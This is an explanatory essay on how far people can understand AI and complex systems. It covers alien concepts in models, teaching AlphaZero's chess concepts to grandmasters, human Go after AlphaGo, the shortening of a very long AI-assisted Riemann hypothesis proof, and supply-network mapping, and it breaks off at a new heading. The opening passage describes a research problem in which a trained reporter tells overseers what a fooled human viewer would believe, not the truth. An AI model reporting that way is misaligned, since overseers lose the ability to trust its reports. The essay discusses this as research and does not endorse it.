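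People can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand. In those cases, a second kind of reporter, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe, would do just as well. The two would give different answers only when a plan fooled the viewer, and then the second would say that the diamond was safe. The training examples therefore don't favor the honest reporter. If the people who wrote the answers made mistakes, training would even favor the second reporter, because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of remedies and found a way that each could fail.

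The problem is difficult even though the question about the diamond uses only ordinary concepts. A solution would translate the model's picture of the world into human terms, so nobody would have to learn to think in coordinates to find out whether the diamond was safe. But someone who wanted to know why a complicated plan worked might still need to learn the model's own concepts.

### The argument from counting

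Pierucci and colleagues argue that a model has room for far more concepts than people can describe. They start by treating each property of the model's inner state as the set of states that have it. For example, a machine with three on-off switches has eight possible states. A property can include or leave out each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 properties. "The first switch is on" is one of them, but most are arbitrary collections of states.

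If the inner state consists of numbers with unlimited decimal places, it has infinitely many possible values. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle list all descriptions, shortest first. A theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor implies that this list can't cover every property. To see why, pair each description with a different state. Then define a new property that includes each of these states exactly when the property in its paired description leaves it out. The new property differs from every property on the list, so it has no finite description.

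The theorem is correct, but we can learn little about AI from it, because it applies equally to a thermostat whose thermometer reading can take any value. Almost no set of temperatures has a finite description, yet the thermostat uses only one set, "below 20 degrees", which anyone can understand.

Real computers also store numbers with a limited number of digits. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a real network therefore has finitely many states, and that a list of states could describe any property. The remaining problem is length, because most properties, like most records of coin tosses, have no short description. Ten switches have about 10³⁰⁸ properties, and fewer than one in 10⁶⁷ has a description that fits in 100 eight-bit characters.

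But most of those properties are noise that a network doesn't use. Pierucci and colleagues count a property as a representation only if it tracks some regularity and affects what the model computes. The weights determine which properties do that, so a copy of the weights is a finite description of every distinction the network uses. That description is far too long to read, but the counting argument doesn't rule out a shorter one. Whether trained models contain concepts with no adequate human counterpart is an empirical question, as Pierucci and colleagues say, and their own examples are hypothetical.

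Even if an AI uses a concept that no person has yet, people might be able to learn it. For most of history, nobody had an adequate concept of temperature as distinct from heat, but students now learn it at school.

### Locating a concept without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues' distinction between locating a representation and interpreting it is more useful than their counting argument. Researchers have located a representation when they can find the same pattern repeatedly, measure when it is active, and consistently change the model's behavior by altering it. They can do this without knowing what the pattern means. Biologists are in a similar position with sperm whale calls, which combine rhythm, tempo and ornamentation in structured ways, though much of their function is unknown.

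One hypothetical example is a pattern in a model that becomes active for a deceptive promise, music that seems about to end but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a picture whose main object turns out to be part of the background. A person might label this pattern "surprise", but the model might be grouping the cases by something more specific that "surprise" only roughly describes.

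Pierucci and colleagues propose finding real examples by looking for patterns that have stable effects but that researchers can't label satisfactorily. This would produce good candidates, but failing to find a label is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers had located the neuron that responds to cats and cars, but for years it seemed to have no single meaning, until Cammarata proposed that it detects V shapes. Anyone who applied the test in 2025 might have listed this neuron as an alien concept.

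The lack of confirmed examples is also weak evidence against alien concepts, because most methods start with a human concept and search the model for it. Even the Jacobian lens, which doesn't start with a human concept, can find only concepts that match a single token. Alien concepts may be more likely in AI systems that learn to cooperate with each other, because their messages need to be useful only to other AIs. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which such systems invented a code that let them do their task almost perfectly but was hard for people to interpret. But such a code can still stand for ordinary things, such as colors and shapes.

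### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess has provided the most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked.

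AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and using its network to judge them. Schut and colleagues compared its preferred continuation with others it rated lower. The network turns each position in a continuation into an inner state, a long list of numbers. The team searched for a set of weights that made the weighted sum of these numbers higher at every step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of the others. If several sets worked, they took the one with the smallest total size, which sets most weights to zero.

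Suppose the inner state has only three numbers. In the preferred continuation they are (2, 1, 5) after the first move and (3, 1, 4) after the second, and in a worse one they are (2, 4, 1) and (3, 0, 2). Only the third number is higher in the preferred continuation both times, so the method gives weight to that number alone. The resulting set of weights is what the team calls a concept. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they looked for a sum that was lower.)

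To find advanced concepts, researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were close in strength, and by the usual rating formula the better one would score about 61% against the other.

Most of the resulting candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested whether it improved more on the rest than it would have from training on other AlphaZero positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

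The second filter tested for novelty. The team fed AlphaZero's network positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and recorded the internal patterns each set produced. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns produced by AlphaZero's games than from those produced by the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 passed the first filter and 175 passed both.

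The first filter discards concepts that are hard to teach, which seriously limits the study as a test of whether some concepts are beyond people. Many of the discarded candidates may have been noise or applied to only one position, but the study doesn't show how many. The student was also a near copy of the teacher, so a concept could pass the filter and still be too hard for a person. The experiment could therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share they can learn.

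Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. No one named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
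|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the fourth only slightly. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. Their published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

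The study also had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

One puzzle illustrates what the players had to learn. White moves a bishop forward, Black chases it away by advancing a pawn, and the bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster originally wanted to put it. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defenses around Black's king because the pawn has advanced. White can then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would leave White losing. Grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and about sacrificing queens, but not about combining them in this way.

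The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the concept's puzzles have in common. If the improvement was real, a person can learn to use a concept that nobody can yet put into words.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go provides evidence from many more players. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with moves that astonished experts. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a later program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After AI overtook them, professionals chose better moves and more often played moves that nobody had tried before.

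*Computers and chess masters* describes two other studies that help to explain why players improved. In one, the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program based on the same kind of AI appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and leveled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. In the other study, Korean players in the army, who had no access to such programs, didn't improve significantly, while players outside the army did. The programs therefore seem to have caused much of the improvement.

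Players may have gained partly by memorizing the programs' opening moves, and a copied move counts as new the first time a person plays it. Players also remain much weaker than the programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no person has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard rating formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

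The remaining gap doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero has concepts people can't learn, because superhuman ability can also come from computing power, as Schut and colleagues point out about AI in general. Someone who had mastered every one of the program's concepts would still examine far fewer positions before each move than the program does.

### Passing on a strategy that a machine found

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,155 people moved through networks of linked nodes, with ten moves per network. Every network was new, so people could not rely on memorized solutions. Each link added or subtracted points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach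 seven rewards of 400, for a total of 2,650.

A small neural network found this strategy in about five minutes by practicing on 1,000 puzzles. Human participants played in groups of five generations, with eight players in each generation, and each new player could watch someone from the previous generation. In the 15 groups made up only of people, just one of the 600 players discovered the strategy.

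In another 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. The next generation could see each player's average score, but not who was a machine, and 90% chose to learn from a machine. In nine of these groups, at least some people used the strategy in every later generation, after the machines had gone. In the other six, the strategy died out. Between 30% and 50% of the people in the later generations of these groups also described the strategy in writing, which means many of them understood it as well as copying the moves.

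Accepting early losses to reach larger gains is easy to understand once someone points it out. Brinkmann and colleagues distinguish how hard a strategy is to discover from how hard it is to pass on, and they chose this one because it was hard only to discover. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help, while strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex to learn and pass on. Those failures are weak evidence of what people could learn with years of study, since a typical session in the main experiment lasted about 14 minutes.

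Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a real-world example of a machine discovery that people can't learn. They say its success has not given biologists a new intuition for how proteins fold, though this may still change. Biologists have little need for one, because they can get the shape from the program. Chess and Go players can't consult a program during a tournament, so they have a much stronger reason to learn from one.

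## How an unreadably long AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was shortened

Mathematicians usually want to know why a result is true, whereas biologists may be content with AlphaFold's answers. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read. Within days, people and AI systems were working to shorten and explain it. The case is therefore a good test of whether reasoning that is too long to read can be made readable.

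The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is ½. The hypothesis implies that a smooth formula predicts the number of primes below any large number about as accurately as any smooth formula could.

Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions an online database of more than 103 billion zeros other than the negative even numbers, all with real part ½. But mathematicians did not know why the pattern always holds.

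### A proof that its author could not fully explain

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was written in the formal language Lean and ran to 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with Claude, verified in Lean").

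The work had taken about six weeks. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps itself. According to Hindustan Times, he conceded in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

Alpöge also said that a version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many outlets repeated the number, but according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that it was a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as saying that he could not produce anything readable, so he released only the code. He admitted that the code was "full of garbage", although it compiled.

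By then, others had already checked it. On 21 November, the communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The statement is Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory have vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the files without errors.
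- Two programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. This was a useful precaution after the bugs found in Lean's kernel and nanoda in July.

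Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumptions in place of proofs. Rubinstein also checked a generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the proof through the program con-leche, which took about three minutes.

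### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Much of the length came from groundwork. A mathematician writing for colleagues can cite a published theorem in one line, but a Lean proof can use a theorem only if somebody has proved it in Lean. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* ("AI proof code for the Riemann hypothesis slashed by 99.5%") describes a volunteer project, rh-trim, which found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of the proof. The rest was groundwork for it, including a good deal of established mathematics that Mathlib had never contained. But 6.6% of the proof is still more than a million lines, so groundwork can't be the only reason for its length. Claude also had no need to be brief, because a checker accepts a correct proof however long it is.

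The volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorems did not use. This could remove only about 8% of the code, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a complete proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all of the code, and the people mainly gave it direction and suggestions. Sernau described the method only briefly. The team replaced each definition with what it stood for until they had one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications there, and then packed the result into definitions again. In the flat version, they could combine steps that had been in separate files. Some parts needed new arguments. For example, the new proof avoids the original's material connected with Vandiver's conjecture, another question in number theory.

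The volunteers' failure and Sernau's success are compatible, because a proof can depend on every one of its steps and still be much longer than necessary. Someone who drives from Paris to Lyon by way of Berlin can't skip any stretch of the road, yet most of the journey is unnecessary. Deleting unused code removes only what the proof never relied on, so making the proof much shorter requires a different line of argument.

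Press reports usually put the reduction at 99.6%. This compares the original's 17.4 million lines with a count of the new proof that leaves out comments and blank lines. The new proof has about 113,000 lines when those are included. Sernau gave the original's length as about 15 million lines. The reduction is more than 99% on any of these counts.

Suppose a reader spends five seconds on each line and works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year.

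| Edition | Lines of code | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 12 years |
| Readable rewriting | 300,000 | 10 weeks |
| Compact rewriting | 76,000 | Under 3 weeks |

Sernau's team released the 300,000-line edition alongside the compact one. The longer edition has a clearer structure, many explanations and a guide for readers, so it is probably easier to study.

A person can read a line in five seconds but often needs longer to see why it is true. Both rewritings also rely on Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines if ITHome is right that the original proof was seven times as long as Mathlib. A number theorist will already know much of what Mathlib contains. One line of Lean can also make the computer search for many small steps, so a proof can have fewer lines without containing less reasoning. That doesn't seem to be the main explanation here, because the original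 took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary one.

The proof could probably be made shorter than 76,000 lines. When Sernau's version appeared, an online commenter called jychang complained that they had already rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. At that rate, the full version would have had about 50,000 lines.

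Alpöge had predicted in the announcement that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and this took five days. thezvi quotes the announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Whether shortening a proof requires understanding it

Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* ("Why mathematicians still can't read the Riemann proof") argues that nobody can shorten a proof without understanding it. Its example is a 49-page AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI published in October 2026. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Doing so requires knowing which steps matter and which are routine.

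Sernau's rewriting suggests that the claim is too strong, at least as applied to people. No mathematician had read the compact edition from beginning to end when it came out. The people involved did not need to understand the mathematics, because Claude could try a simplification and a proof checker could establish whether the result was still a proof. Rubinstein later tested the compact edition with six checkers, and all of them accepted it. Whether Claude understood the mathematics is debatable.

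This method requires a proof checker. An AI that shortened the argument for a pension reform might leave out the one consideration that mattered, and no program could detect the omission.

### How far people understand the proof

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version a day later, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide divides the proof into two parts. The first uses published theorems to show that the Riemann hypothesis follows from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The second has to prove that bound, but the guide only reduces the problem to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

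The first part is now fairly easy to follow. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) ("The Riemann hypothesis explained to human beings") describes a six-page note on it that Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, wrote with help from ChatGPT and published on 2 December. The idea is that a zero in the wrong place would disturb the distribution of the primes too much. If every relevant zero has real part ½, the smooth formula for the number of primes below *x* is off by roughly *x* to the power 0.5. A zero with real part 0.6 would sometimes cause an error of roughly *x* to the power 0.6. For *x* = 10²⁰, the error would then be about a trillion instead of ten billion.

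Holtz's note uses a specially weighted sum over the primes instead of the ordinary count, and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The value at *j*⁴ counts 4*j*³ times, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so these few samples can stand in for the whole range. A zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing widely enough to exceed the limit somewhere, so if the sum always stays within the limit, there is no such zero.

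Holtz leaves the proof that the sum stays within the limit to the Lean code, as Rubinstein does. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis shortened by 99.6%") gives the general idea, based on a 15-step summary by Rubinstein. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and these two properties conflict. A simple case is a whole number divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size, which can only be zero. The proof itself uses a far more elaborate conflict of this kind.

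The construction needs a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long to make it. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* lifts, or about 1,000 when *X* is a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

A team at the University of Zagreb, led by Siniša Slijepčević, worked through the proof with its own AI system. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* ("A great success for a science faculty professor"), Slijepčević says that about ten explanations of the basic ideas appeared within a day of the announcement, but that they covered only the surface 15–20% of the proof. He compares the rest to a very deep hole that the team had to dig out layer by layer. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts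 to keep them on track. The team ended up with a written account of the whole proof.

While preparing it, the team noticed that some key steps used results by the Croatian mathematicians Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whom the code never named. A specialist who recognizes a known theorem can treat a long stretch of code as one familiar step, which makes the proof much easier to follow. Chess masters use the same kind of chunking to take in a position at a glance.

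Several other written versions exist, including a 1,687-page account published by one project and a 1,155-page one prepared by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did much of the writing, and Root.cz reports that nobody has yet independently reviewed all of it. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist in London, had expected roughly these lengths. In HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* ("AI proves the Riemann hypothesis; humans struggle to decipher it"), he predicted that mathematicians could get the proof under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000.

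By early December, Slijepčević thought a professional mathematician could read and check the entire proof, but would probably need several years. If that means three years for 1,000 pages, the reader would spend about six hours on each page, which is slow but not absurd for research mathematics in which almost every page is hard.

On 29 November, Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, announced an extension of the proof to further zeta functions, which belong to certain number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. The extension takes three theorems from the literature as axioms instead of proving them in Lean, so someone still has to confirm that the Lean versions match the published ones. Saha had argued that understanding the proof might let mathematicians extend it and open up new areas. Axiom's work suggests that at least some extensions can come before understanding,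 since nobody could have read the whole proof in nine days.

### Mathematicians on proof without explanation

For most of the history of mathematics, mathematicians could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so anyone who was sure of a result also had some idea of why it was true. Lean can check a proof that no one has followed, so mathematicians can now be sure of a result without knowing why it is true. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote on 23 November that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

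Many of Calegari's colleagues valued the first much less without the second. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the question in science and mathematics is why, and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, says "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and compares such work to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

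These criticisms rest on a view of the subject that the mathematician William Thurston set out in 1994. He wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people think more clearly, not if they meet a quota of theorems. By that standard, merely confirming that the Riemann hypothesis is true, as nearly everyone expected, is worth little.

Calegari agreed that understanding is the goal and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin," but he defended Alpöge. He compared him to someone who finds the book containing the proof in a library of every possible book, an image he borrowed from the mathematician Daniel Litt. Alpöge, he said, had not claimed to have written the proof in the traditional way.

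Progress since then supports Calegari's view. People who want to know why the hypothesis is true now have a correct argument to examine, which they did not have in October. Slijepčević believes that the most valuable ideas are in the part that was hardest to extract, so Tao's judgment may apply only to the first few days. Later progress doesn't resolve Conrad's complaint, which is about conduct. Alpöge left others to explain the proof, and they needed a great deal of computing to do so.

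### Badly explained proofs and proofs too long for a lifetime

A proof can be unreadable because its author explained it badly, or because even the best explanation would take longer than a lifetime to absorb. Bad explanation clearly made the original 17 million lines harder to read. It is less clear why the current versions are still so long.

They are at least short enough to read in one career. At six hours a page and 2,000 hours a year, a mathematician could get through about 13,000 pages in 40 years, many times the length of Naskręcki's account. Slijepčević also thinks a much simpler proof exists. Mathematicians already have several elegant partial proofs of the hypothesis, each with a gap that nobody has been able to fill, and he hopes an idea in Claude's argument will fill one of them. Alpöge goes further and says the hypothesis "should be easy". Neither has shown that such a proof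 exists.

Logic guarantees that some theorems have no proof short enough for anyone to read. Suppose a formula could take any provable statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. A program could then determine whether a statement was provable by checking every possible text up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all of mathematics, so no such formula exists. Some statements that fit on one page must therefore have only enormously long proofs. This doesn't establish whether any theorem that mathematicians care about is one of them.

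The best-known candidate, the proof of the four-color theorem, is older than modern AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that Alpöge's proof is not the first controversial one to depend on a computer. The four-color theorem states that any flat map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They listed nearly 2,000 small arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth color would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that this smallest map could not contain any of them, so no map needs a fifth color.

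In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of proof. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can check it as a whole, but nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this one. Accepting the theorem meant trusting that the computer had worked properly, which Tymoczko considered closer to relying on an experiment. He imagined a brilliant Martian whose proofs are too long for anyone on Earth to follow, so people begin to accept results because the Martian vouches for them. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, though people may have better reasons to trust the computer.

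Claude in November 2026 was much like Tymoczko's Martian, except that nobody had to take its word. Independent programs checked every step, and people could examine those programs. This makes it much safer to trust the result, but the proof still isn't surveyable. Similarly, Georges Gonthier verified a proof of the four-color theorem in 2005 with the proof checker now called Rocq. This removed most of the doubt about the computer's work but didn't give people anything shorter to read.

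The two proofs were hard to survey for different reasons. Anyone could follow Appel and Haken's strategy, but their proof was long because it had a huge number of separate cases with no known common reason behind them. At first nobody could follow the strategy of Claude's proof, and much of its length came from groundwork and needless detours. The detours were far easier to remove than the cases. Sernau's team made the Riemann proof about 200 times shorter in five days, while mathematicians took until 1997 to cut the list of map arrangements by two-thirds, to 633, which is still far too many to check by hand.

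## How much of a supply chain or a power grid people can follow

Nobody has a complete list of the steps that bring a loaf of bread to a shop, whereas anyone with enough time can read every line of the Riemann proof. The farmer, the mill, the trucking company and the baker each know their own part and keep their own records. A large system can be hard to follow because data are missing, because it has too many parts, because the parts feed back on one another, or because a human mind couldn't make sense of it even with all the data. In supply chains the main difficulty is missing data. People have far more data about power grids, but events there can happen too fast for them to follow.

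### Knowledge scattered among many people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody has all the facts needed to plan an economy centrally, because they exist only in scattered pieces that are incomplete and often contradict one another. He mainly meant knowledge about a particular time and place, rather than scientific knowledge. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle this week. Statistics lose such facts because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, even when a decision depends on the difference.

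In Hayek's view, people can manage without understanding the whole system because they can respond to prices. Suppose a tin mine closes. Tin becomes more expensive, so firms that use it buy less, and some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though only a handful know about the mine. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches a few dials.

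A price is a very coarse description of a market, and how useful it is depends on the decision it is used for. Hayek thought it made no difference to the users of tin whether the metal had become scarcer because a mine had closed or because somebody had found a new use for it. That seems right for a can maker deciding how much tin to buy this week. A can maker considering rebuilding the factory to use aluminum would want to know the cause, because a strike may end within a month but an exhausted mine will not reopen.

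This argument is about access to facts, not the ability to understand them. Hayek even allows that it is "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to find the market's solution. AI is nearly the opposite case, because the owner of a language model has access to every number in it and still can't explain how it works. Better records can improve access, but they can't capture everything, because nobody has had reason to put some of the relevant facts into words, such as which supplier would work through the night for an old customer.

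### How little of the supply network anyone has mapped

The world has more than 300 million firms and an estimated 13 billion supply links between them, according to *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023). The number of links is a rough estimate that assumes an average of about 40 domestic suppliers per firm, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Understanding supply networks would have a significant impact*. Someone who read one link a second without a break would need about 410 years to read them all, and most of the list would be out of date by then.

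No complete list exists of which firms supply which others. A firm can see its own suppliers and customers, but not its suppliers' suppliers, and some firms have tens of thousands of direct suppliers. The most complete maps come from value-added tax (VAT) records, because some countries collect data on each sale from one firm to another. About 170 countries have this tax, but by 2023 researchers had used such records to map virtually all domestic trade between firms in only 11 of them and several Indian states.

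Each of these maps covers only one country, but supply chains cross borders. Pichler and colleagues propose that the European Union use trade records it already collects to join its members' maps into one that would cover nearly 20% of the world economy. They don't expect countries on bad terms to share such data, since anyone who wanted to do damage could use a map of critical suppliers to choose targets. Researchers can fill some gaps indirectly. For example, Reisch, Heiler and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring supply networks from mobile phone data*, reconstructed a national supply network from telephone records. But two firms that often call each other don't necessarily trade, so such a map is partly guesswork.

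### How one failure spreads through five firms

Even a complete map of a supply chain doesn't show at a glance what happens when a firm fails. In a hypothetical town, five firms make up the bread business. The yeast maker sells only to the bakery. The mill sells 60% of its flour to the bakery and the rest to households. The bakery sells half of its bread to a sandwich factory and half to a grocer, for whom bread makes up 30% of sales. The bakery can't work without yeast, and the sandwich factory can't work without bread, but the grocer can still sell its other goods.

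| Firm | Monthly sales | Lost if the yeast maker fails | Lost if the grocer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast maker | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Mill | $45,000 | $27,000 | $13,500 |
| Bakery | $100,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Sandwich factory | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Grocer | $200,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| All five | $500,000 | $342,000 (68%) | $266,000 (53%) |

If the yeast maker fails, the bakery stops, then the sandwich factory, and the grocer has no bread to sell. The idle bakery also stops buying flour, which hurts the mill. If the grocer fails, the losses spread only to its suppliers and their suppliers. The bakery loses half its sales, so it needs half as much flour and yeast. The yeast maker, the smallest firm with 1% of the town's sales, can therefore do more damage than the grocer, the largest with 40%.

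These figures assume that nobody finds a replacement. If the bakery can get the same yeast from another town by the next morning, the town loses 1% of its sales instead of 68% when the yeast maker fails. Hayek thought that goods keep flowing because of such adjustments, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. Tax records don't contain local facts such as whether another supplier can step in.

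### The most critical firms in Hungary

Diem, Borsos and colleagues made a similar calculation for a whole country in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2022). They used anonymous 2017 VAT records from the Hungarian central bank and kept a link between two firms only if they had traded at least twice, which left 91,595 firms.

The records show who sold to whom, but not which purchases a firm can do without, so the team made assumptions based on industry. They assumed that farms, factories and builders stop production if they lose a type of physical input, as a bakery would without yeast, but lose only part of their output if they lose a service such as consulting. Shops and service firms were assumed to lose output in proportion to whatever is missing. The team also assumed that a supplier with a small share of its market is easier to replace.

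They then removed one firm in a computer simulation and calculated how much its customers could still make and its suppliers could still sell. They did the same for the customers' customers and the suppliers' suppliers, round after round, until no firm's output changed by more than one percentage point. They repeated the whole procedure for every firm in the country.

The failure of the median firm put less than 0.0002% of the network's output at risk, and only 165 firms put more than 1% at risk. But 32 firms, or 0.035% of the total, each put about 23% at risk. Roughly two-thirds of these 32 depend on one another so heavily that if one stops, they all stop, which is why they each put nearly the same share at risk. The others are mostly small firms that supply this group, like the yeast maker in the town. The largest of the 32 is about 10,000 times the size of the smallest, so nobody could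 have identified them by size.

Diem and colleagues write that the full network is too large and dense to draw meaningfully. No one could have followed the simulation by hand either. The large number of parts made it hard to discover why these 32 firms matter, but the reason takes only a few sentences to explain, and anyone who understands the five-firm town can understand it.

The 23% figure is less reliable than the general pattern. When the team dropped the assumption that some suppliers are easier to replace, the critical group grew from 32 firms to 743, and the output at risk rose to 30%. The model also leaves out foreign trade, a serious gap for a small country that trades as much as Hungary. And it ignores losses like the mill's when a lack of yeast shuts the bakery. In the five-firm town, leaving these out would lower the estimated total loss from 68% to 63%.

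The network also changes quickly. Of the 32 critical firms in 2017, 12 had not been critical a year earlier. A firm can become critical just by winning a new customer, and it may never find out because it sees only its direct trading partners. A government that wanted to watch such firms would have to redo the map every year.

Computing power becomes a limit when researchers want to test remedies. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) describes a search for safer arrangements of suppliers, which requires recalculating the risk after every change. This took too much computing for all of Hungary or Ecuador, so the researchers worked on smaller networks taken from the national ones.

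### Toyota's map of its suppliers

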